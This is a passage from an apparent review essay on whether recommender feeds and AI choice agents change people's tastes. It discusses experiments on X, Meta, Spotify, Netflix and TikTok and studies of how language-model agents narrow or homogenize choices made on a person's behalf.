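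Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat meta-preferences as limits on what an AI may do, rather than as another thing to maximize. One of these limits, bounded influence, caps how much and how fast a person's preferences may change, measured against a baseline that depends on the setting. For a tutoring system, the fair comparison may be a human tutor, whose job includes changing pupils' interests. For someone with an addiction, a baseline of no intervention would protect the addiction. Varying the baseline is more sensible than using a random feed everywhere, but it makes choosing the baseline a moral judgement, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. They leave the sizes of the limits for others to work out.

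Asking for consent would let the user make more of that judgement herself. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences could ask her before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred. If it had inferred that she loved 1970s musicals, she could explain that she only watched them with her mother.

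This proposal still requires forecasts. A service can warn a user that she may come to like political arguments only if it can predict that change, and the network in the 2022 study made its worst errors about the recommender that changed people most. The proposal also leaves open whether to ask the user before or after her tastes change. Before she has heard any opera, she may refuse something she would have been glad of, but afterwards her approval may be a result of the change.

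Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender could change the user's meta-preferences, so that she permits changes she would once have refused. They think this would be harder than changing ordinary tastes, because they regard meta-preferences as more stable, but they don't know how much harder. Asking her only once, before the feed has had time to influence her, would prevent this, but it would also hold her to an answer she gave when she knew least about what she might come to enjoy.

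## Field experiments and audits of deployed feeds

Researchers can test whether deployed feeds change real people, not just simulated ones, by running a field experiment. They alter the feed for a random group of a service's users and compare that group with other users. Researchers can also audit a feed by creating their own accounts and recording what the feed shows them.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

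In 2023, people on X could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without X's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and asked which feed they were using. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and paid $2.50 to those who used the assigned feed and answered a second survey. 4,965 people completed the study.

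About three quarters of the participants had started on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest on the chronological one. Some people switched the algorithm on and others switched it off, so the researchers could compare each group with similar people who kept their original feed.

| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
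|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Average share of policy priorities that matched Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

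Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table, while switching it off had no statistically significant effect on any of them. After seven weeks, people who had switched it on held opinions close to those of people who had been using it all along.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. An index of engagement rose 0.14 standard deviations. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, how much warmer they felt toward their own party than toward the other, or how satisfied they were with their lives.

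Switching the algorithm off moved the opinion index only 0.02 standard deviations further in the conservative direction. This experiment had three times as many participants as the other one, so a reversal as large as the original shift would almost certainly have shown up.

To explain the difference, the researchers compared the posts in the two feeds. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each. News organizations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% of those in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had larger shares of posts from political activists (27%, versus 22% in the chronological feed) and entertainment accounts (52% versus 42%), and slightly more conservative posts (17% versus 15%).

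People who switched the algorithm on also started following some of the conservative activists it showed them. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts she found through it, so their posts keep appearing in her chronological feed.

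A chronological feed follows a simple rule, but its contents depend on choices the user may have made while an algorithm was picking her posts. A legal right to turn off personalization therefore gives her less of a fresh start than it seems.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. No participant switched to the algorithm for seven weeks and then back again, so the researchers inferred the effect of switching it off from people who had been using it for much longer. People who had picked the chronological feed were also older, more educated and more likely to use X for news than other users. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. Someone who has deliberately avoided the algorithm may react to it more strongly than someone who never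 thought about it.

The shift also came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. So the feed may have strengthened opinions people already leaned toward, which is a smaller change than giving them new ones.

### Why Meta's experiment found nothing

An earlier and much larger experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), found no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, the researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. Princeton University's policy school (Princeton SPIA, 2023) puts the sample at about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Meta, which owns both services, took part in the research.

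Changing the feed affected how people used the services. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut daily use by about a fifth. On Facebook, it also cut uncivil posts by 43% but raised content from untrustworthy sources by 69%. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in people's political knowledge, their positions on issues or their feelings about the other party.

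The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues only tested switching the algorithm off, and switching it off on X had no effect on opinions either. The choice of feed did not change feelings about the other party on X or on Meta's services. Gauthier and colleagues also studied people who had been avoiding the algorithm, and asked about current events such as the Trump investigations. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions about current issues may shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer.

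The leaders of the Meta project offered other explanations. Three months may have been too short, people had used these services for many years, and they had other sources of news. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, adds that participants with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked by an algorithm. If an algorithm leads a user's friends to talk about immigration, she will hear about it from them whatever her own settings.

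In the Meta studies, the outside academics had the final say over what they published, but Michael Wagner, whom the project had asked to judge its rigour, concluded that Meta set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. He still called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. Gauthier and colleagues avoided this problem by working without X's involvement, but they had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had kept to the assigned feed.

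Iyer also reports that, over the whole study, people with the chronological feed spent 2.2 hours more on TikTok and 5.6 hours more on YouTube, increases of 36% and 20%. The less engaging feed gave people some time back, but they spent part of it with other recommenders. Changing a single app to protect slack may therefore achieve less than the app's own records suggest.

### A reminder to go to bed

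On X, people changed what they followed after an algorithm showed them new accounts. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), the algorithm seems to have changed after people responded to something new.

The experiment took place on one of China's largest short-video services, where a typical user's feed shows about 400 videos a day. The company asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, it promoted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random tenth of its users.

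The service ranks each video by a score that predicts how the user will respond. For users in the treatment group, the late-night score of a reminder became

score = *f*(user, video, context) + *b*

where *f* is the ordinary prediction and *b* is a small bonus. The bonus made a reminder more likely to reach the feed but didn't guarantee it, and it disappeared once the user had received one reminder.

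Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder to go to bed during the campaign, compared with 2% of the control group. The treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. These averages include the many people who never got a reminder. Among people who saw one only because of the bonus, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93%.

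Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, long after the service had stopped promoting the reminders.

Two checks suggest that the experiment worked as the researchers intended. The campaign had no effect on people who couldn't have received the bonus because they never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. It also didn't change how long people watched live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender doesn't control.

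### The inaction zone

Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender new information about its users. Before the campaign, the system had shown some people little celebrity content because it predicted they didn't want much, so they had few chances to show that the prediction was wrong. The booking system that always chose the diner's familiar restaurant had the same problem.

The researchers describe this with a model. Let *m* be the share of celebrity content that the system thinks a user wants, which is also the share it gives her, and let *θ* be the share she really wants. The more closely the two match, the more she watches. After observing her for a while, the system arrives at a new estimate:

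new estimate = (1 − *ω*) × *m* + *ω* × *θ*

Here *ω* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much her recent behaviour has revealed. Because retraining is costly, the system changes her feed only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold. The researchers call the range of smaller differences the inaction zone.

Suppose the system gives a user 20% celebrity content, she would like 60%, and the threshold for changing her feed is 10 percentage points. On ordinary nights she sees so little celebrity content that *ω* is only 0.1. The system's estimate of her preference rises by 0.1 × 40 = 4 points, to 24%, and her feed stays the same. Now suppose her response to the campaign raises *ω* to 0.5. The estimate rises by 20 points, to 40%, and the system changes her feed. The change remains after the campaign ends because nothing lowers the estimate again.

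Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration. It resembles the London Underground strike, except that the commuters themselves learned about the routes and could use that knowledge however they liked. In the model, the software learns about the viewer and uses that knowledge to keep her watching, and she may not learn anything about herself.

The best evidence for this account is that the mix of videos changed. During the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos was 3.9% higher in the treatment group's feeds than in the control group's. The shares of anime and sports were 2.5% and 1.3% higher, while those of books and cars were 2.4% and 1.8% lower. In general, categories gained more if fans of celebrity content had been seeing a lot of them before the experiment, as one would expect if the system had revised its estimate of these users' tastes.

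The reminders might instead have worked as advertisements that made people want more entertainment. To test this, Luo and colleagues looked at the share of recommended videos that people watched. If the reminders had mainly advertised celebrities, this share should have risen most in the categories closest to celebrity content. It rose in almost every category, but not significantly more in those. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. They admit they can't rule out a general advertising effect, in which the friendly celebrities made people like the whole app more.

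They also argue that the campaign was too small to work as advertising, since it changed at most about one recommendation in 400. But a single short video also gives a recommender very little to learn from, so it's surprising that it could change a feed for two months.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The model predicts the biggest change for users whose tastes the system had been unsure about. Celebrity content's share of the feed did rise most, by 1.7%, among people who had been seeing a moderate amount of it, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. After the campaign, celebrity content gained only 0.6%, much less than games did.

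Time of day may explain part of this pattern. The recommender uses the hour to score videos, so people who stay up later may get more games and fewer books because that is what it shows at night. The change in the feed would then be partly a result of the extra late-night viewing rather than its cause. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations.

### A hidden taste or a new one?

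Even if Luo and colleagues are right that the recommender learned something, it could have learned about a taste that viewers already had or one that the campaign had just given them. Their model assumes that viewers already had the taste, since it holds the value *θ* fixed and only the system's estimate of it can change. The data don't test this assumption.

Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the extra viewing, but neither it nor the viewing records can show whether the taste is new. A man who now watches clips of singers every night might have enjoyed them the week before if he had been shown them.

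Late-night use jumped by about 14% in the first week and then fell back, and by the eighth week most of the effect had gone. The sudden jump counts against the explanation that people were acquiring a taste over months, since viewing would then have started low and grown. The decline counts against a stable hidden taste, since viewing would then have stayed high once the system found it. However, part of the decline could have come from the control group catching up, because the recommender also learns from other people's behaviour.

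A better test would vary the number of clips each person sees. One or two good clips should be enough for people to discover a taste, as one visit was enough to judge the unknown restaurant, but if people construct the taste, the effect should grow with every clip. This experiment can't make that comparison because the company promoted at most one reminder to each person. Another test could show some people the new content for a month, withhold it for several more, and then check whether they look for it themselves.

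The extra viewing may also be weak evidence of taste of either kind. Luo and colleagues describe it as a better match between viewers and videos because they measure the quality of a match by how much people watch. But someone can watch games until four in the morning and wish she had gone to sleep. That wish is a meta-preference, which their model leaves out. The researchers acknowledge this limit and leave the question of whether people were better off to future work.

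A few people may have taken the advice. Among users who hadn't opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group. This evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that a reminder can help someone who isn't yet in the habit of staying up.

### How much variety a feed leaves

Researchers can measure whether feeds narrow what people try more easily than whether they change what people want. An early experiment at Spotify found that personalization can narrow each person's choices while making people differ more from one another. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) studied 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service, over two weeks in 2019. All of them saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". For one group, a neural network picked the podcasts based on each user's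 music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same sex, age group and country.

Holtz and colleagues found that personalized shelves raised the number of podcasts played by 29%. Nearly all of the increase came from people who would otherwise have played none, so personalization helped them try something new. The researchers measured choice diversity across podcast categories with the kind of entropy formula others have used to study people's movements around a city. Among people who played at least one podcast, choice diversity was 11.5% lower with personalized shelves, but their choices were 6% more distinct from the average listener's.

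The drop in diversity is hard to interpret. Personalization changed who listened to podcasts at all, so the two groups of listeners weren't strictly comparable. Diversity still fell when the researchers estimated the effect only for people who would have listened either way. But most people who tried podcasts probably played very few in two weeks. If someone has played only one podcast, their measured diversity depends only on how many categories Spotify has attached to it. Someone who starts with a single cookery show hasn't necessarily developed narrower tastes.

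The effects also reached parts of the app that the experiment had not changed, such as search. There, people with personalized shelves played 10% more podcasts, and what they played was 3% less diverse. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations may affect preferences. It could also mean that people searched for the next episode of a show they had found on the shelf.

Results differ on other services. Holtz and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations maintained or increased individual diversity but made people's purchases more alike. They attribute the contrast to differences in the algorithms, settings and measures. All of this research predates today's recommenders, so it's more useful for showing that individual diversity and diversity across people can move in opposite directions than for predicting what a current feed will do.

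### What Netflix's recommendations add

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures from Netflix. The researchers built a statistical model of what about two million American subscribers watched over 35 days in 2025. The model estimates how much each title appeals to each subscriber, based on what they have watched before, and adds a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The researchers then used the model to predict what would happen if Netflix chose its recommendations differently.

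| Recommendations replaced with | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| An older kind of personalization | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing. If four shows split all viewing equally, concentration is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one show gets 70% and the other three get 10% each, it is 0.52.

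These numbers are predictions, because Netflix didn't give anyone a random homepage. But the researchers tested the model against an experiment in which Netflix made some categories of title more prominent and others less so for several million people. The model's predictions of what people would switch to agreed well with what they did (a correlation of 0.86).

By this estimate, personalization spreads viewing over many more titles than a list of hits would. This is evidence that recommenders don't always push everyone toward the same things, but the estimate doesn't measure how varied one person's viewing is.

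The prediction for random recommendations bears on the random feed that Carroll and colleagues used as a baseline in their simulations. According to the model, subscribers with a random homepage would still watch something on 84% as many days, but would hardly diversify their viewing. They could search for what they wanted and would pass over most of the unfamiliar titles on the screen. Offering people new things evidently does not ensure that they try them, as London's commuters also showed.

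Zielnicki and colleagues also compared Netflix subscribers who are recommended a title with average subscribers who aren't. The first group is much more likely to watch it. About 51% of this gap exists because Netflix picks people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 7% comes from the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone, and 42% comes from the stronger response of the people Netflix picks. Some of the 51% may itself reflect earlier recommendations, because the model infers people's tastes from what they watched before, and Netflix had recommended much of that too.

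How much this benefits viewers remains unclear. The measured benefit is to Netflix, which employed most of the researchers. A subscriber might watch on more days because she finds better films, or because she starts watching something on the homepage when she had meant to do something else. Zielnicki and colleagues say that such explanations would have different implications for viewers' welfare, which they decline to estimate.

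### Sixty-eight artificial viewers

An audit can measure how often a feed offers something outside a user's known interests. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) created 68 accounts that behaved like young Americans with one or two fixed interests. Each account first searched for videos on its assigned topic and watched 25 of them. It then scrolled through TikTok's "For You" feed for up to an hour a day over 9 or 15 days. A language model used each video's description and soundtrack to classify whether it matched the account's interests. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second or two.

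For accounts focused on US politics, 60% to 80% of the feed soon matched their interests. TikTok tried other material in short bursts around the third and sixth days, when only about 20% of videos matched. Outside these bursts, 10% to 20% of videos were about other topics.

Even at 10%, someone who scrolls through 400 videos a day would see 40 that didn't match her known interests, far more than the diner's booking system would have allowed. But TikTok chooses those videos too, and the audit doesn't show how varied they were or how the system picked them.

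TikTok also followed some interests much more readily than others. The researchers assigned each of 32 accounts a single political or scientific topic, and let them watch any cooking videos that appeared. Accounts assigned US politics received 5,117 videos on it, compared with 735 for the theory that the earth is flat, 126 for vaccines, and only 6 for climate change. Cooking videos gradually took over the feeds of the accounts with non-political topics.

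Pecher and colleagues see this as a positive result because it steered accounts away from topics that attract misinformation. But half of the climate change accounts were looking for videos that took the problem seriously. A teenager with the same interest would see many cooking videos and might conclude that there was little to watch about climate change. Topic popularity didn't fully explain the difference, since vaccine hashtags were about as popular as political ones.

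One advantage of artificial viewers is that their tastes cannot change, so any drift in the feed must come from TikTok or the supply of videos. For the same reason, they can't show whether the feed would have changed a person. They also don't linger on videos out of unexplained curiosity. A real teenager might do so with a video about astronomy, which could send her feed in a new direction. TikTok may also treat new accounts differently from established ones, and the artificial viewers' accounts gave unusually strong signals by liking every video they watched to the end.

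### What the comparison groups were doing

Everyone in the comparison groups of these experiments still had feeds. Spotify's comparison group saw popular podcasts, the Chinese service's group saw that service's ordinary recommendations, and people who left X's algorithm kept following accounts they had found through it. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of changing one feed, not the effect of growing up with feeds or living in a society where nearly everyone uses them.

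The experiments were also short. The podcast experiment lasted two weeks, the one on X seven weeks and the one on Meta's services three months. Luo and colleagues followed people for nine weeks, including the campaign itself. A few weeks or months is long enough to change what someone watches at night or thinks about a news story, but people usually take years to find out what work they like or how they want to live. An opinion that shifts in seven weeks may also shift back later. And a small effect on one person could grow if her friends' feeds changed at the same time, but experiments that assign individuals at random tend to miss this.

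Experiments that pay people to leave a service come closest to comparing life with and without a feed. Gauthier and colleagues mention two. In the first, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In the second, leaving before the 2020 election seems to have lowered support for Trump, though the result fell short of the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance. Iyer describes the second experiment, in which some of about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users deactivated their accounts for six weeks. They had already spent years on these services and could still use TikTok. The researchers measured which other apps and news sources people used, what they knew about politics and how they planned to vote, but not whether they used the free time to take up a hobby.

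## Experiments on AI agents that choose for people

A feed ranks options, but the person using it still picks one. A Netflix subscriber who scrolls past a Korean thriller to reach a sitcom at least knows the thriller exists and has made a small judgement about it. If an AI agent picks the film for her, she sees only its choice, so she can't tell whether she would have ranked the options differently. She may miss discovering that she likes thrillers. If people construct preferences by comparing options, she also misses a chance to form her own.

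An AI agent's choice may depend on things unrelated to the person it is choosing for. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had three AI models shop for "a typical person" in a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. All three models favoured the top row. The researchers estimate that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left product out of eight identical ones about 37% of the time, three times as often as chance. Instructions to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the row the model favoured changed from the bottom to the top, a change that a shopper who saw only the delivered product could not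 notice.

Keeping the final say doesn't guarantee that people compare options either. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested the common assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Fifty specialists analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points, a coin toss decided which of two defensible options the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

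Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Most of these experts would probably have defended the opposite choice if the random assignment had gone the other way. However, both options were defensible, so the experts had little to lose by going along with the agent, and choosing a statistical method is different from choosing a film.

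### Measuring two kinds of variety

The most direct evidence on taste comes from *The Basic B**** Effect* (2025, revised 2026). In two studies, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues measured how distinctive and diverse agents' choices for people were.

To measure distinctiveness, they took the median popularity of the chosen items and reversed it, so that less popular choices score higher. To measure topical diversity, they used

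−Σ *p* log₂ *p* ÷ log₂ *k*

where *p* is the share of choices in each category and *k* is the number of categories. This is the same entropy formula that other researchers use for people's movements around a city, rescaled to run from 0 (everything in one category) to 1 (an even spread).

Suppose a woman picks four films from a service with four genres, and two agents each pick four films for her.

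| Who chose | Films | Viewers of each, in thousands | Median | Topical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | One from each genre | 50, 200, 400, 900 | 300 | 1 |
| Generic agent | The biggest hit in each genre | 800, 900, 1,000, 1,200 | 950 | 1 |
| Personalized agent | Three obscure documentaries and a drama | 20, 40, 60, 200 | 50 | 0.41 |

The generic agent makes her choices less distinctive without narrowing them. The personalized agent makes them more distinctive but much narrower.

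Matz and colleagues also measured what they call psychological diversity. In the first study, this was how much followers' personalities differed between the chosen Facebook pages. In the second, it was how much the descriptions of the chosen items differed in meaning. The second measure fits the name less well, since films with very different plots may appeal to the same people.

### Fifty pairs of Facebook pages

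The first study used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered personality tests between 2007 and 2012. The researchers selected 1,000 American users and 110 pages that each of them followed, or 110,000 choices in all. They used 10 of each user's pages to describe the user to the personalized agent and randomly sorted the other 100 into 50 pairs.

GPT-4o then chose one page from each pair, acting as either a generic or a personalized agent. The generic agent received no information about the user, while the personalized agent received her age, gender, ten pages and a 20-line profile that GPT-4o had written from her status updates. For comparison, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random.

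Both agents chose pages that were more popular than the random picks, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalized one. But the personalized agent narrowed the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. A drop of 0.31 would move the median user to about the 38th percentile in range of topics.

The study's weak point is its comparison with random picks. Because the user had followed both pages in every pair, the random picks are a fair sample of what she liked, but they aren't what she would have chosen. One pair in the paper's example prompt is Beyoncé and a page called Grilling Out, and a user who had to drop one might well have kept Beyoncé too. Anyone who chooses by a consistent standard is likely to end up with a narrower set than random picks would produce. So the study shows that the agents chose a skewed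 sample of people's tastes, but not that people would have chosen more widely. The agents also couldn't lead anyone to something new, because they chose only among pages the user already followed.

The data are also old. The researchers measured popularity by counting followers among myPersonality users, which gave Eminem 12,353 and Edith Piaf 69. GPT-4o was trained on text written long after 2012, and it may have favoured acts whose later popularity these counts would miss. Following a page in 2010 took no effort, so it may be weak evidence of what someone enjoyed. The researchers also had to drop about 8,000 of the 50,000 pairs, mostly because the generic agent didn't name one of the two pages.

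### Films, books and podcasts

The second study has a better comparison because people made their own choices. Matz and colleagues recruited 348 adults who were willing to share their ChatGPT histories. Each person browsed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked 10 to 15 of each, making 12,097 choices in total. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number for each person from the same catalogues. The generic agent again had no information about the person, while the personalized agent had a 20-line profile that GPT-5.2 wrote from the person's messages to ChatGPT.

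The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The two studies used different measures and comparisons, so the direction of each effect is more informative than its size.

| | Generic, Facebook study | Personalized, Facebook study | Generic, catalogue study | Personalized, catalogue study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Random picks from pages followed | Random picks from pages followed | People's own choices | People's own choices |
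| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Neither agent in the catalogue study reduced both distinctiveness and diversity, although according to the paper's subtitle agents reduce both. The generic agent's picks were far more popular than people's picks but spanned more genres. The personalized agent's picks were less popular than people's and spanned about as many genres, but their descriptions were more alike.

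The two studies used different comparisons, which may explain why personalized agents lowered distinctiveness in one and raised it in the other. People choosing for themselves picked much more popular titles than a random draw from the catalogue would have, perhaps because they recognized those titles. The agent read a description of every title, so it didn't need to recognize any. Matz and colleagues suggest that personalized agents may sometimes help people explore less popular options, which counts against the worry that AI optimization shrinks unoptimized space.

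Which of the two losses matters more depends on the purpose. The generic agent's list of one famous film from each genre might suit someone who is still finding out what she likes. But Mill thought society benefits when people try unusual things that others can copy, and few people would do so if everyone's agent chose the same famous films.

The researchers also varied the order in which people saw the catalogue. Some saw it in random order, some in an order GPT-5.2 had chosen for a general audience, and some in an order it had chosen for them. The order barely changed what people picked. The only significant difference was that people with the personalized order picked titles that were slightly more popular than those picked by people with the random order. At Spotify, by contrast, a personalized shelf of podcasts changed how much people listened and how varied their listening was. Order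 probably mattered less in the catalogue study because people could look through all 150 titles and had to choose at least ten, whereas nobody can look through everything on a real service. Still, the result suggests that delegating a choice can have a much larger effect than rearranging the options, at least when people have time to look through them.

### One choice at a time

The agents in the table above picked a whole list at once, but real agents will often buy one thing or choose one evening's film. Matz and colleagues therefore tested agents that picked one title at a time, and varied what the agents knew. The agents' choices differed greatly from people's own in topical diversity.

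| What the agent knew | All titles at once | One title at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | +0.29 | −0.80 |
| A profile | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| The person's own choices in the study | −0.04 | −1.58 |
| Both | −0.02 | −0.83 |

An agent that picks twelve films at once can balance the list. When the generic agent picked one film at a time, the researchers removed each chosen title from the catalogue but didn't show the agent its earlier picks, so nothing prompted it to switch genres.

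Agents that worked from the person's choices had a different problem, because the researchers added each new pick to the list of things "a person has previously chosen". If the agent's first pick was a thriller, the person then seemed to like thrillers a little more, which made another thriller more likely. Researchers have found the same feedback loop in simulated feeds, except that here the person doesn't have to click. These agents couldn't repeat the person's own picks, but if anything, that should have pushed them toward other genres.

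This is the most worrying result in the paper, because a shopping agent that relies on a purchase history and buys one item at a time works much the same way. But a real user can switch off a film or return a coffee grinder, and a well-designed agent would learn from that feedback, which the agents in the experiment did not get.

Picking one title at a time didn't always lead agents to choose more popular titles, though. Agents that knew only the person's choices picked less popular titles than people did when the agents picked one by one, and slightly more popular titles when the agents made a whole list.

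Most personalized agents also failed to match how adventurous each person was. People who had chosen varied lists were generally no more likely to get varied lists from their agents. Agents that knew the person's choices did better at this, particularly when they picked everything at once.

### Do newer models do the same?

Matz told CBS News (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*) that language models predict the most likely next word, and that "by definition, that's average". This explains the generic agents' choices well, but not why personalized agents picked less popular titles than people did. It also leaves open whether better training or a different prompt would change the result.

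GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are no longer leading models, but the tests of other models are less direct. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a bias toward popular answers in multiple-choice questions, which have correct answers, unlike a choice of film. The bias didn't shrink as models in one family grew 64 times larger, and it persisted in Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was weaker in models that reason before answering.

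EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) describes tests in which a shopping agent's choice matched at least one other agent's 73% of the time. More specific requests changed some of the choices. This is weak evidence, because the study comes from a venture capital firm and the figure means little without knowing how often human shoppers choose the same products.

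### Telling an agent or showing it

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares two ways an AI agent can learn what its user prefers, from her instructions or from her past choices. In the experiment, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received each person's choices and another received the instructions. Both then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

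The agent given past choices was right 74% of the time, and the one given written instructions was right 71% of the time. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time, so most of the accuracy came from knowing what people in general prefer. Two well-selected past choices were enough for an agent to be as accurate as the one with written instructions. The results were similar with GPT-5.4.

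People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words, because accuracy rose to 73% when Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices. The gap was wider for people whose choices violated the standard theory of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The theory rules this out because the second pair of options is the same as the first with both chances divided by four. Such a person may find it hard to write a rule that covers both choices.

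People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% handed their decisions to the agent that predicted them better, a share not reliably above chance.

Three percentage points is a small advantage, and lotteries are a narrow test. People's words can be very informative about their taste in books and products. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues found that a language model that read people's past reviews made recommendations about as well as a conventional system trained on roughly a million interactions. This is compatible with Ellis and Huang's result, because a review describes something the person has already tried, while Ellis and Huang's participants had to state a general rule in advance.

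Words can also express what a record of choices leaves out. Cruz and colleagues point out that preferences about single items may not reveal a wish for variety. A woman who has watched forty crime dramas can tell her agent that she is tired of them, or that she wants to learn to like opera, but her viewing history would show neither. Past choices predicted people slightly better in Ellis and Huang's experiment, but agents that relied on them alone narrowed people's choices the most in the catalogue study. An agent that predicts a person well may therefore be a poor guide if that person wants to change.

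### Tastes that have not formed yet

Neither method works if the user has no preference to convey. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. Asking how deep she wants it is useless, so an agent has to show her some boots or explain what the tread does.

In a small study, researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants could then state a preference 85% of the time when given examples and 75% of the time when given explanations.

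The researchers also tested five models with simulated shoppers who started out knowing few of their own preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it received every preference at the start. When it and the shopper had to work out the preferences in conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 28% of the time. No model brought out more than 54% of a shopper's preferences, and none volunteered explanations of technical features. Giving two of the models the shopper's history didn't help, but making the models describe items more fully did, which suggests designers could fix part of the problem.

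Saracay and colleagues describe their simulated shoppers as constructing preferences, but each shopper has a fixed target item from the start and so, in Plott and Slovic's terms, discovers its preferences. The sweater study can't distinguish between the two accounts either. Someone who says she likes a wide neckline after seeing three examples may have recognized an old taste. She may also have formed a new one from the examples the agent showed her, in which case the agent was helping to form her taste more than learning it.

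We can't rely on an AI copy of a person to predict what she would come to like. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes copies that behaved as if they were better informed and more rational than the people they imitated. For example, they didn't reproduce people's tendency to favour a middle option. If people form preferences partly from how a choice looks at the time, a copy that doesn't reproduce this effect will end up with different preferences.

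### Living with an agent's choices

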